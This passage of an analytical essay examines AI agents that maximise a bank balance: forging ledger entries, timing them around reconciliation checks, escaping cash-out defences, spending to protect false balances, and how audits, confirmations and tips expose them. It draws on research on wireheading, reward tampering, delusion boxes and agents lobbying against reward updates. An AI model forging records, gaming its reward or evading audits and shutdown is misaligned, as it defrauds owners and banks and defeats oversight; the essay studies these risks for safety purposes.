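| Daily average | $101,000 | $101,000 | $4,500 |
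| Valid claim on day 30 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |

If the agent cares about the final balance, the false entry on day 10 is useless and the honest profit is better. But the agent can still end the month with a very high balance if it waits until day 28 to make the entry, because the bank doesn't reverse it until day 31. Checking the account only at the end of the month therefore shifts the incentive to make a false entry to the last few days.

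An agent that wants the highest balance can make the false entry at any time, and an entry that lasts one minute may work as well as one that lasts a month. If the agent wants the highest average balance over 30 days, a false amount *F* that stands for *d* days adds *F* × *d* / 30 to the average, which here is $100,000. To add as much honestly, starting on day 10, the agent would have to earn about $143,000 and hold it for the remaining 21 days.

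These figures also depend on how often somebody reads the balance. Citigroup's mistaken $81 trillion credit lasted a few hours. If the bank removed it before the end of the day, a record of closing balances would not include it. But the hourly average over a 30-day month would rise by $675 billion if the credit stood for six hours.

When a bank corrects a mistake, it can date the correction to the day of the original entry so that interest is calculated correctly. If a false $1,000,000 credit to an account holding $1,000 is corrected this way, the highest balance calculated from the corrected entries is $1,000, but the daily balances saved at the time still include $1,001,000. A false entry therefore adds far less value under a goal that refers to the corrected history, provided somebody discovers the entry before scoring, so scoring rules are one possible safeguard.

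An objective that counts money moving through an account, rather than the balance, can go wrong even when every entry in the record is accurate. If an owner rewards an agent for total deposits into an account, the agent can send the same $1,000 back and forth between that account and another. Fifty round trips produce $50,000 of deposits, and the owner still has $1,000.

### Units that change the number without changing the wealth

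If a goal names no currency, an agent can choose one. At 2026 exchange rates, $1,000 is more than a million South Korean won, so converting a dollar account to won would raise the figure more than a thousandfold. In Bithumb's mistaken payout, by contrast, the unit changed but the number stayed the same.

Naming a currency in the objective does not fix the currency's value. If a balance grows from $1,000 to $50,000 while prices rise a hundredfold, the agent has done very well in nominal terms, which count dollars, but in real terms, which adjust for prices, the balance buys half as much as before.

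Redenomination has the opposite effect on the number. In 2005 Turkey replaced every million old lira with one new lira. Prices fell by the same factor, so nobody was poorer, but an agent that counted lira would have lost 99.9999% of its balance. It would have had a strong reason to move into another currency beforehand.

On Ethereum, the blockchain usually stores each holder's cryptocurrency tokens as a whole number, and a separate "decimals" setting tells wallet software where to put the decimal point. USDC and DAI are each meant to be worth a dollar, but USDC has six decimals and DAI has 18. One USDC is therefore stored as 1,000,000 and one DAI as 1,000,000,000,000,000,000. An agent that reads the stored whole number as its balance could multiply it by a trillion by swapping USDC for DAI, for a small fee.

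Debts raise a more ordinary problem, because borrowing $1,000,000 raises an agent's gross balance by that amount but leaves its balance net of debts unchanged. The overpaid policewoman's account also showed money that she was obliged to return. An agent maximising its gross balance would borrow from anyone willing to lend, at almost any interest rate, as long as the repayments fell due after the scoring date. If the goal covers only one account, the agent can also move its owner's savings there from the others.

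A goal of maximising the balance net of debts needs a complete list of those debts, and somebody can falsify that list too. Deleting a $1,000,000 loan from it raises the net figure as much as adding a false $1,000,000 to the account.

### A 2008 argument about dollars

Commenters argued over some of these ambiguities in 2008 under *Magical Categories*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. The post criticised the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to build machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then pursue it as their goal. Yudkowsky objected that many different concepts fit any set of training examples. A machine that has learned "smile" from photographs of people might count a tiny molecular smiley face as a smile, and nothing in the photographs would show that it was wrong.

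A commenter whom others called Tim replied that companies were far more likely to build early AIs to maximise their own worth. "A utility function measured in dollars seems fairly unambiguous," he wrote. A utility function gives each outcome a number so that an agent can choose the outcome with the highest number.

Someone replied with a link to an article on hyperinflation. Tim then switched from dollars to wealth, which he proposed to measure in gold, silver or barrels of oil. He thought wealth was easy to measure and hard to counterfeit.

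Another commenter was not satisfied with either version, arguing that an AI that wanted dollars could take control of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and issue more of them than any business could earn. If it wanted things convertible into oil, it could open an oil bank and issue far more vouchers than it had barrels. Tim objected that such vouchers would be worthless in the market and that everybody, including the AI, would realise this.

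The reply was that the oil bank would still exchange any particular voucher for a barrel. If the utility function values vouchers one at a time, each is worth a barrel, however many there are. The commenter compared this to how people often value the gold in Fort Knox, multiplying the market price per ounce by the number of ounces, although selling it all would make the price collapse. The price also collapsed when Hyperbridge's attacker sold a billion tokens.

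Tim's deeper objection was that the other commenter had confused wealth with a counter that represents it. He wrote that the goal was to maximise real access to resources, and that an AI with this goal would not want a false number. He cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's view that AIs will try to prevent "counterfeit utility". The other commenter agreed that an AI would guard against counterfeits, but said it would use its existing utility function to decide what was counterfeit, so this would not help designers who had written the wrong function.

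Tim and his opponent were both right, but about different agents. Tim described an agent that already wants wealth, which would have little use for a false balance it can't spend. His opponent was asking whether writing "dollars" or "barrels of oil" into a utility function would produce such an agent, and Tim never showed that it would.

Tim's last suggestion was to count the grams of gold that one could buy. He accepted that this was imprecise but doubted that a billionaire would care about ending up with slightly too much gold. Counting in gold deals with hyperinflation, but it doesn't correct false entries if the calculation starts from the recorded balance. If gold were $100 a gram, a false entry of $1 million would raise a $1,000 balance from 10 grams to 10,010.

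### Goals about the world and goals about measurements

Tim's distinction between wealth and a counter is an example of the broader distinction between wanting the world to be a certain way and wanting to observe that it is. *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, offers a test for telling them apart. Would you kill someone for $100 if a drug would then make you forget it and you could never find out? Someone who cared only about their own perceptions would probably say yes, but someone who cared about the victim would refuse, even though they would never experience the difference.

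The same test works for balances. Suppose a stranger offers to make an agent's screen show $1,000,000 forever, in return for everything in the account. An agent that wants to see a large number should accept, but one that wants the core ledger to contain a large number should refuse. It can predict that the ledger will contain zero, even if it will never see that.

A footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* applies the distinction to the design of AI systems. A reinforcement learning agent receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that increase it. If maximising reward is its only goal, it may "wirehead", or take over the source of the reward and set the reward as high as it likes. The footnote contrasts this goal with a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs. Wireheading is an extreme form of reward tampering, in which an agent changes the process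 or record that measures success instead of doing the intended task.

Rewarding an agent each day according to its bank balance therefore adds the reward to the chain of numbers, after the balance shown on the screen. If the agent's goal is the reward itself, and it can reach the program that calculates it, it can leave the bank alone. The bank's controls for preventing, detecting and reversing false entries would then not affect it.

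Some people doubt that a goal about the world solves the problem. In an online discussion of AI researcher Daniel Dewey's work, Welch (2011) argued that some hardware must always calculate how valuable an outcome is, whether one calls it part of the agent or part of its environment. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise it could modify that hardware, so wireheading would always be possible.

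Welch is right that it would be possible, but an agent also needs a reason to do it. Suppose an agent chooses between plans by predicting what each will do to the core ledger. One plan is to rewrite its own evaluating program so that every outcome gets full marks. The agent has to judge this plan with its current program, and it predicts that the ledger will still contain $1,000, so the plan scores badly. This defence works only if the agent really chooses this way and predicts the state of the ledger rather than its own future scores. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either condition.

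A goal about the world can still be the wrong goal. A bank's ledger is part of the world, and an agent can want it to contain a large number without being confused about anything. Such an agent would refuse the stranger's offer, check that its information was accurate, protect itself against faked screens, and then forge a ledger entry. The agent's owner treats the ledger only as a measurement of what the bank owes, so the owner would consider the forgery reward tampering even though it achieves the agent's goal.

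Yudkowsky's argument about training examples suggests that this would be hard to notice in advance. In nearly all the accounts an agent is likely to practise on, the screen, the copy, the ledger and the valid claim show the same figure. Agents that have learned to care about different ones will behave in much the same way until the figures differ. An owner could make them differ in a test, for instance by letting the agent find a $1,000,000 credit it knows is a mistake, and watch whether it reports the credit or counts it as part of the balance.

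## Why the cash-out stage matters less to an agent that values the record

An agent that counts a mistaken $1,000,000 credit as part of its balance has what it wants without withdrawing a cent. It seems to follow that defences at the cash-out stage are useless against it. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A human thief gains from a false or stolen balance only by turning it into money or goods.
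2. Many defences against fraud work by blocking or delaying that step.
3. A balance maximiser gains from a false balance as soon as the ledger contains it.
4. Defences at the cash-out stage therefore don't reduce what a balance maximiser gains.
5. Only discovery and reversal can stop it.

The evidence on money mules supports the claim about human thieves, with some exceptions. For example, an executive who fakes a company's bank balance to reassure its lenders may never try to withdraw the money, and mainly needs the figure to last until the loan comes through. That is close to what a balance maximiser needs, although the executive wants the figure only to get the loan.

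The claim about defences is true, and the difference is, if anything, larger than claimed, because an agent that doesn't move the money also avoids the alarms that moving it can set off.

The claim that a maximiser gains from the entry itself is almost true by definition, except that the agent gains nothing if the bank removes the false balance before it counts towards the agent's goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses the legal liability of AI agents, uses "want" in a purely behavioural sense, in which an agent wants something if it acts in complex ways that tend to bring it about. The claim needs only this sense of "want", so the agent doesn't have to feel anything about the number.

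Whether cash-out defences reduce the maximiser's gain depends on how long the balance has to last and whether the agent ever needs to spend money. The claim that only discovery and reversal can stop the maximiser is wrong.

### What a false million is worth to each

Some invented figures show how much the condition about time matters. Suppose a thief gets a false $1,000,000 into a ledger and has to wait three days for a hold to end. The survival probability, meaning the chance that a false balance still stands at a given later time, is 60% on day three. The thief then has a 30% chance of getting the money out through mules and would keep 70% of it, so the expected gain before any punishment is

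$1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = $126,000.

A maximiser that values the balance on day three needs only the first of those three factors, and expects $600,000. If it instead values the balance after a year, when the survival probability has fallen to 1%, it expects $10,000.

To compare the thief with the maximiser, it is more useful to change one defence at a time and see whose expected gain falls. Asking which of them is better off makes little sense, because the thief gains money to spend while the maximiser gains only a higher figure in a ledger.

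| Illustrative case | Thief | Maximiser, day three | Maximiser, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as above | $126,000 | $600,000 | $10,000 |
| Mules succeed a tenth as often | $12,600 | $600,000 | $10,000 |
| The bank blocks nine in ten false entries | $12,600 | $60,000 | $1,000 |
| Survival is a tenth as likely | $12,600 | $60,000 | $1,000 |

Better defences against mules hurt only the thief, while preventing or reversing the entry hurts everybody.

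The 1% chance of surviving a year is quite favourable to the agent. If the bank were equally likely to find the entry on each day, a 60% chance of surviving three days would imply about a one in 10^27 chance of surviving a year. A 1% chance makes sense only if a few false entries are hidden well enough to pass the early checks, after which nobody is likely to look at them again.

Once a thief has cashed out into notes, it no longer matters to them when the bank finds the false entry. The maximiser skips cash-out, the hardest step, but its million stays in the bank's own ledger. If the bank removes the money before the balance is counted toward the maximiser's goal, the maximiser fails.

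The agent with a year to wait might therefore do better to behave like the thief, taking the money out through mules and paying its 70% share into another account that its goal also counts. The money there would be real, and if nobody traced it, the agent would expect $126,000 instead of $10,000. Leaving the false balance in place works better only if its probability of surviving until scoring is above 12.6%. At a constant daily risk, that probability would fall below 12.6% after about 12 days. So cash-out defences can matter even to an agent that never wants to spend anything, if it has to wait long enough and its goal covers more than one account.

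### Deterrents that lose their force

A withdrawal limit of $10,000 a day would hold a thief to $30,000 over three days, however large the false balance. The limit would have no effect on an agent that withdraws nothing. Such an agent also avoids the risk that mules will keep the money or talk to the police, though it might still need help from an employee with access to the ledger.

Prison is a large part of what deters human thieves. If the thief in the example had a 20% chance of going to prison, and would pay $1,000,000 to avoid it, the expected cost of punishment would be $200,000 and the theft wouldn't be worth attempting. Prison doesn't deter an AI agent in this way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that sanctions change people's conduct through their bodies, assets and feelings, none of which an AI agent has in the usual sense. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds it unclear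 what punishment could mean for an agent without a body.

A balance maximiser is not indifferent to a fine that comes out of its account, because the fine lowers the number. This makes it different from a robot that is indifferent to money, which "won't be deterred by any level of legal sanction", according to Lemley and Casey's *Remedies for Robots* (2019). The two legal scholars argue that whether a robot can be deterred depends entirely on its code.

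In the day-three example, the agent has a 60% chance of gaining $1,000,000 and a 40% chance that the bank catches the entry. A fine on discovery would make the attempt a bad bet only if it were above $1.5 million. An agent with $1,000 of genuine money in its account can't pay that, so the fine wouldn't deter it unless the ledger can show a large negative balance. An agent managing $10 million could pay it, and would have good reason to leave the ledger alone. But the $10 million belongs to the agent's owner, so the owner would bear the fine. That could encourage owners to choose their agents carefully, although Lemley and Casey warn that responsibility for a robot is often split between designers, manufacturers, owners and users, so lawmakers have to be careful about whom they make liable.

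Reversal alone doesn't penalise the agent, because it only removes the false balance and leaves the agent where it started. If the agent loses nothing by making the entry, even a 1% chance of keeping the balance makes the attempt worthwhile. Lemley and Casey see the same weakness in disgorgement, a remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over their gains. People may find it humiliating to lose everything they made, but a robot wouldn't, so disgorgement would fully deter a robot only if the authorities caught every case.

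*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) advises against building agents that fear punishment. It observes that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and warns that a system with strong ones might resist shutdown or hide its defects. A balance maximiser has a lasting preference about a ledger, and would care about its own future only as far as that affected the balance.

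*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible sanctions for AI agents that break the law, including disabling, modifying or destroying them and confiscating their assets. It doubts that the threat of these would deter an agent whose motives differ greatly from ours. But some of these sanctions work even if they don't deter the agent, because it can't make false entries once its owner has switched it off.

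The bank can therefore still prevent the false entry, as well as discover and reverse it, and the owner can still shut the agent down. Prevention leaves no false balance to find. Shutting the agent down after it has made the entry stops it from making more or protecting the existing one, but the account still shows $1,001,000 until somebody at the bank finds the false million and removes it. If the entry needs no upkeep, an agent that cares only about the ledger may lose nothing by being shut down.

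### The delusion box

The general idea predates AI agents with bank accounts. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what a highly intelligent agent would do if it could tamper with its own view of the world. They based their agents on AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that is provably optimal in a certain sense but no computer could run.

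Normally an agent acts on the world and receives an observation in return. Ring and Orseau put a device called the delusion box between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an action and also a program *d* for the box. If the world produces the observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*). At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to output any observation.

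Take a reinforcement learning agent, whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and *r* the average reward it would get without using it. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least *P*. If the agent leaves the box alone, it can expect at most

*P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1,

which makes the generous assumption that it would get perfect rewards in any world without a box. It will therefore use the box once

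*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

An agent that honestly earns half the maximum reward would switch by the time the probability reaches 67%, and one that honestly earns 90% would switch by 91%. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough to be as sure of the box as the argument requires.

They also considered an agent that wants to reach a goal as soon as possible, with the value of success halving at each step. Suppose the goal is to see a balance of $1,000,000, and the agent could fake this with the box in one step or earn it in eleven. By their formula, it would use the box if it thought the chance of having one was more than about one in a thousand (2^−10). A third agent, which wanted to predict its observations correctly, would use the box to feed itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that wanted to learn about its environment would not use the box constantly, because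 it would learn very little from observations it had chosen itself.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements", support them with "arguments", and claim full proofs only where they have them. A more recent paper, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), proves a simpler version. If an agent can always take an action that gives it the maximum observed reward, and honest work always gives less, the best policy is to take that action every time. The proof is short because it starts from strong assumptions. In banking terms, it assumes that nobody can prevent the false entry and nobody will ever reverse it.

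The delusion box exactly models an agent that wants to see a large number on a screen, but from the owner's side a forged entry in the core ledger is much the same. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) lists the parts of a reward process that an agent might tamper with: the user's feedback, the observation from which a program works out the reward, the program itself and the memory that holds the result. It gives the delusion box as an example of tampering with the observation. If an owner rewards an agent by reading its bank ledger, a false entry is also tampering with the observation.

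Leike and colleagues suggest that tampering may need a different remedy from ordinary mistakes in a reward function. A better definition of success helps with mistakes, but tampering bypasses the definition, so designers may have to secure the hardware and software instead. For a bank balance, that would mean controlling who can write to the ledger.

Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky had criticised in 2008, replied to Ring and Orseau with a different remedy. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed that an agent first use its observations to build a model of the world and then judge outcomes by what is happening in the model. Such an agent has no reason to use a delusion box, because false observations would only make its model worse. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He believes they are resting happily in the kitchen although he can't see them, and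 he wants to avoid delusions about how they are.

Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two examples but doesn't prove that it works for every agent of this kind. A designer also has to describe in advance which things in the learned model should count. For a business, he suggests, these could include its debts and earnings. The method can prevent self-delusion, but the designer still has to choose the right record. If the agent's description of "money in the account" matched the bank's ledger, the agent would still want to forge an entry.

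### Paying to protect the number

*Artificial intelligence wireheading*, an online post, asks why superintelligent agents in general would do anything else if they could simply write the number they want. It predicted that such an agent would increase its own reward figure and then lose interest in everything, including orders from people.

Ring and Orseau had already given one reason to doubt this. In the second half of their paper, the environment can change the agent's code. In the simple case they consider, the only possible change replaces the agent with a simpleton that always sets its own reward to zero. An ideal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then acts exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. The reward-seeking agent already gets the maximum reward at every step, so it can gain more only by making this last longer.

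Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reached a similar view of advanced agents that learn their goals from rewards. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen argues that an agent that controls its own reward sensor can always use more energy to build "an ever-more-secure fortress" around that sensor, so, under the paper's assumptions, it always will.

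The main objection to the argument about cash-out is that a balance maximiser has reason to protect its balance, and protection may cost money. The agent might want to pay for computing power to keep up a disguise, for a faked statement from another bank, or for an employee's silence. None of the people selling these will accept a balance that the agent can't transfer to them, so it may need to cash out after all.

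Cohen's agent gives up nothing it values when it uses more energy, whereas money spent from the account lowers the balance, so a balance maximiser has to find the right amount. Let *B* be the false balance, *s* the amount the agent spends on protecting it and *q*(*s*) the survival probability after spending that much. If the money comes out of the balance, the agent should choose *s* to maximise

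(*B* − *s*) × *q*(*s*).

For an illustration, take *B* = $1,000,000 and

*q*(*s*) = 1 − 0.5e^(−*s*/50,000).

With no protection, the false balance has an even chance of surviving. Every $50,000 of spending cuts the remaining risk by about 63%.

| Spent on protection | Survival probability | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $500,000 |
| $50,000 | 82% | $775,000 |
| $112,000 | 95% | $841,000 |
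| $200,000 | 99% | $793,000 |
| $500,000 | nearly 100% | $500,000 |

The best amount to spend on protection is about $112,000. (Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(*s*/50,000) = 10.5 − *s*/100,000, which we solve numerically.) The first dollar adds about $10 to the expected balance by making the million safer, and costs only 50 cents because the agent had an even chance of losing that dollar anyway. After $112,000, another dollar would add about 95 cents and cost about the same. Spending half a million would leave the expected balance no higher than spending nothing.

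This assumes the agent can spend the false balance freely. If the bank has placed a hold on the account, the agent can't spend any of it, and the expected balance stays at $500,000. An agent that gets past the hold but has to use mules falls between these two cases. With the thief's 30% chance and 70% share, each dollar it withdraws produces 21 cents of spendable money on average. If we treat that average as a fixed exchange rate, the agent's best plan is to withdraw about $188,000 to spend $40,000, which raises the expected balance to about $628,000.

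| Source of the money | Spent on protection | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|
| None, because a hold blocks every withdrawal | $0 | $500,000 |
| False balance, at 21 cents per dollar withdrawn | $40,000 | $628,000 |
| False balance, spent freely | $112,000 | $841,000 |

So cash-out defences constrain the agent again when it has to pay for protection out of the false balance. These figures probably understate the constraint, since an attempt to withdraw $188,000 might itself alert the bank.

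But the agent may have other money. Its original $1,000 is genuine, and a hold on the false million needn't stop the agent from spending it. Under the same formula, spending that $1,000 on protection adds almost $10,000 to the expected false balance. If the agent can also spend a company budget that its goal doesn't count, it has no reason to stop at $112,000. As with Cohen's fortress, each extra dollar makes the million a little safer without reducing the balance the agent cares about. Limiting what else an agent can spend may matter as much as freezing the false balance.

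The objection also depends on whether money buys much safety. If the 50,000 in the formula were instead more than 1,000,000, making protection more than twenty times less effective, the agent would do best to spend nothing. This may well be the case inside a single bank, which can take back a mistaken deposit without anyone's permission. A lawyer's letter wouldn't stop the bank, so money would be more useful for keeping it from finding out.

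Businesses make a similar calculation when they decide how much to spend protecting their data. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains the best-known approach, the Gordon-Loeb model, in which a company keeps spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. For two broad classes of formula linking spending to risk, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss without extra protection. Later researchers found formulas for which the best amount is higher, though Maryland Smith Research (2026) still presents the 37% limit as a practical benchmark.

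Without protection, the expected loss on the false million is $500,000, so the 37% limit would be about $184,000. The agent's $112,000 is well below that. The Gordon-Loeb model counts the cost of protection slightly differently, because a company in that model pays for security out of separate funds and values them in full. Counting the cost that way in this example would raise the best amount to spend only to about $115,000.

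*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes a simulated agent that made a trade of this kind. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps, and its reward at first comes from building petrol cars. People in the simulation can update the reward function, but the agent can delay them by lobbying. Without a special correction to its incentives, the agent's best policy was to divert some resources from making cars to lobbying. The factory's resources were usable from the start, however, whereas a false balance must be cashed out before it can pay for anything.

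Some agents may need money to keep running. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) treats running out of resources as a kind of forced shutdown, which can change how an agent behaves long before it happens. Suppose an agent pays for its own computing and has to keep altering records to hide that its million is false. If the million is on hold and its genuine money runs out, the agent stops running and can no longer alter the records. An agent whose owner pays for the computing would not have this problem.

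An owner can also deliberately restore the cash-out stage by making it part of the agent's goal. *Reward button alignment*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes an AI that wants a person to press a button. The person gives it a bank account with $100,000 and promises to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from the account. After the withdrawal, they will wait a year before pressing it while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal or suspicious. A faked balance would not help this agent unless it passed the bank's withdrawal checks and went undetected for another year.

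Byrnes still calls this a terrible plan for controlling powerful AI. The agent wants the button and doesn't value the billion dollars for its own sake, so once it is capable enough, it could skip the bank and go after the button.

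## How false balances are discovered

To find a false balance, somebody has to compare it with another record or the money itself, or hear about it from someone who knows. Whether a faked $1 billion could pass the year of checking in Byrnes's plan depends on what the lawyers and accountants compare it with.

| Channel | What somebody compares | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | Total debits with total credits | A false entry with a false partner |
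| Reconciliation | The ledger with the assets or with a second record | Anything that comes and goes between checks |
| Outside confirmation | The ledger with another party's answer | An answer that the forger wrote |
| Audit sampling | Some entries with the documents behind them | Entries outside the sample, and small amounts |
| Tips | What a person has seen with what they would expect | A fraud with no witnesses |
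| Withdrawals | Recorded balances with the money available to pay them | Balances that nobody tries to withdraw |

### Comparisons inside the institution

Double entry is the quickest of these checks and the easiest to satisfy. Bank software normally refuses an entry whose debits and credits differ, so an agent using the ordinary system has to choose a matching debit before it can post anything. It could use a suspense account, where clerks put amounts they can't yet explain. The books would balance, but someone is responsible for clearing old items from that account, and a million dollars with no paperwork would look more suspicious every week.

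Citigroup's mistaken $81 trillion credit to a customer in April 2024 shows why it helps to check totals as well as individual entries. According to Estrada, two employees checked the transaction and missed the error, but a third caught it 90 minutes after posting by noticing a problem in the bank's account balances. The bank told Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, that the error lay "between two Citi ledger accounts", so Citi could find it from its own records even if the customer never touched the money.

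A smaller error might have gone unnoticed for longer. The false credit was more than 500 times Citigroup's market value of about $150 billion, and would have distorted any total that included it. The bank had ten known errors of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before, as Lake notes, but these counts include only errors that somebody noticed.

A bank can catch false entries whose debits and credits match by comparing the ledger with its assets, because a ledger entry doesn't add cash to the vault. If the bank checks every 24 hours and a false balance appears at a random time, the mismatch goes undetected for 12 hours on average. An agent that can choose when to act will do so just after a check, which gives it nearly the full 24 hours before the next one. If its only goal is the highest balance, it can remove the entry before that check, though both changes may remain in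 the transaction history.

### Five-minute checks in South Korea

After Bithumb's mistaken payout in February 2026, South Korea's financial regulator examined how often exchanges compare their ledgers with their wallets. *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (Financial Services Commission, April 6, 2026) reports that three of the five main exchanges did so only once every 24 hours. The exchanges were also poorly prepared to halt transactions automatically if they found a large gap.

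The regulator ordered checks every five minutes, with automatic halts when a large mismatch appears. Outside accountants would verify the holdings monthly instead of quarterly. Exchanges would also have to publish how much of each currency they held and how much their ledgers showed. Until then, they had published only the ratio between the two (채, 2026, *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*).

A false balance can go unnoticed in the ratio of coins held to coins owed if the exchange has coins to spare. If an exchange holds 1,010 coins and owes its customers 1,000, a false credit of 10 coins would lower the ratio from 101% to 100%, which still looks healthy. The inspection found that every exchange held at least as much as its books showed, according to MLex, a regulatory news service, but this doesn't rule out false balances no larger than the surplus. Bithumb had only 175 bitcoin of its own,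 according to 동아일보's *가상자산거래소 5분마다 장부-자산 대조* (2026), so its error was thousands of times too large to hide this way.

All five exchanges now run the five-minute checks. *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다…5대 거래소 잔고대사 모두 '5분 이내'로 축소* (임, 2026) gives the dates, from data that the supervisor sent to a member of parliament.

| Exchange | Interval found by the inspection | Interval in October 2026 | Current system since |
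|---|---|---|---|
| Upbit | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | November 2022 |
| Digital X (formerly Korbit) | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | March 9, 2026 |
| Bithumb | 24 hours | 2 minutes | May 2026 |
| Coinone | 24 hours | 5 minutes | June 1, 2026 |
| Gopax | 24 hours | 5 minutes | August 26, 2026 |

Gopax missed the end-of-May deadline by almost three months. For now, the requirement comes from the industry's own rules. The law meant to include it was still a bill on November 12, when *해킹 의심 시 코인 입출금 막는다⋯금융위, 거래소 보안 강화* (윤, 2026) reported on a meeting between the regulator and the exchanges.

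It is less clear whether the automatic halts are in force, because the October data cover only how often the exchanges check. At the November meeting, the regulator promised not to penalise exchanges that block deposits and withdrawals on suspicion of a hack, since current law clearly allows this only once a hack is certain. A halt after a ledger mismatch is a different case, but exchanges may also have doubted that the law allowed it.

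For a balance maximiser, the halt matters much less than the check. Stopping trades keeps people from selling coins that don't exist, but leaves the false number in the account. The exchange learns from the check that the number is wrong, although a mismatch in the total doesn't show which account contains it. As 채 points out, the check also doesn't prevent the false entry. Even with a check every two minutes, an agent that wants a high balance for one minute could get it.

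People can also tamper with the comparison. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their employers. In 7% of the 2,402 cases in its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the fraudster had forced or altered an account reconciliation. Checking frequently does little to expose a false entry if the person or agent who made it can also write the result of the check.

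### Peregrine: asking the bank and hearing from the forger

Outside confirmation is meant to avoid this problem. An auditor who wants to know whether a company has $200 million in a bank can ask the bank, and the reply is good evidence provided it actually comes from the bank.

Confirmation forms that auditors sent by post failed to expose the false bank balances at Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa. The founder, Russell Wasendorf, stole customers' money and forged bank statements to cover the gap for nearly 20 years. The statements carried the address of a post office box that he had rented in the bank's name. When the auditors sent their forms there, Wasendorf collected them, filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and sent them back, so the forms matched the statements he had forged.

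In 2012 the National Futures Association, which oversees US futures brokers, began confirming balances through an electronic system that sent requests directly to the banks. Wasendorf could no longer choose where the requests went. That July he attempted suicide and left a signed confession. Peregrine had reported more than $220 million in the account, which held about $5 million.

Peregrine was still paying customers who asked for their money when it collapsed, so a rush of withdrawals did not bring it down. An agent in Wasendorf's place that had never spent a cent would have faced the same electronic request to confirm its bank balance, and its false balance would have been exposed just as his was.

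Confirmation works less well when the false balance is in a customer's account. A bank's auditors sometimes write to customers to ask whether they agree with the recorded balance, or ask them to reply only if they disagree. Auditors are more likely to find missing money than extra money this way, because a customer whose account is $1,000,000 short will probably object, while an agent with $1,000,000 too much will confirm the figure, and plenty of people would keep quiet too. The letters can still expose the false million if the forger debited another customer's account to match it, since that customer would have a reason to complain.

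The agent's owner might also answer the auditor honestly. But an owner who lets an agent handle the account may let it handle the mail too, in which case the auditor's letter would again go to the forger.

### What an audit leaves out

Auditors can't examine every account at a large bank, so they take samples. If a bank has 1,000,000 accounts and the auditors choose 200 at random, they have a 0.02% chance of picking the one with the false million. Ten such audits in ten years would raise the chance to only about 0.2%.

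Splitting the money up doesn't help the forger here. With the false million spread across 1,000 accounts, the chance that at least one of them is in a single sample is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000 ≈ 18%.

In practice, auditors usually give larger balances a greater chance of selection, which makes a single large entry riskier than this example suggests.

Auditors also plan their work around materiality, the size above which an error could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. A common starting point is 5% of profit before tax. For a bank that earns $400 million, that is $20 million, twenty times the false million. Auditors who found a forged $1 million entry would take it seriously, since fraud matters even in small amounts, but they don't design their tests to find every error of that size.

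In the ACFE cases with usable data on losses, external auditors were the first to find 37 frauds, while account reconciliation first revealed 77. The frauds the auditors found had typically lasted 18 months, compared with 8 months for those found through reconciliation. This doesn't prove that reconciliation would have caught the auditors' cases sooner, because the two methods may have found different kinds of fraud, and some of the auditors' cases had presumably already got past a reconciliation.

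### Tips, and a fraudster with nothing to show

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method at 15%. Employees gave 55% of the tips and customers 21%. Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud typically found it after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one.

Tips come from witnesses, and a balance maximiser may have fewer of them than a thief. It doesn't need a money mule, who might talk, and with access to the ledger it might work alone. About half of the frauds in the survey involved two or more people, each of whom could give the others away.

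Spending attracts attention too. The most common warning sign among the fraudsters was living beyond their means, which 39% of them did, and 29% had financial difficulties. An agent that leaves its false million in the account shows neither sign. It's hard to know how many of the tips began with a colleague noticing such signs, and without a tip, another channel might still have caught the fraud later.

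Most thieves try to keep stolen money out of sight, but a balance maximiser tries to produce a large balance in an account that its owner can read, which makes it easier to catch. An owner who put in $1,000 and finds $1,001,000 will probably ask where the rest came from. The owner is best placed to notice a false balance, but may see nothing wrong if they believe the agent is a brilliant trader.

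### When customers ask for their money

Withdrawals test a balance in a way that paperwork can't, because the bank has to produce the money. An agent can partly avoid this test by never withdrawing, and in one respect this advantage is larger than it looks.

A hypothetical bank keeps all its customers' money in cash. It owes genuine customers $50 million and holds $50 million. Somebody then credits an account with a false $1 million and debits Cash, so the ledger shows $51 million in cash.

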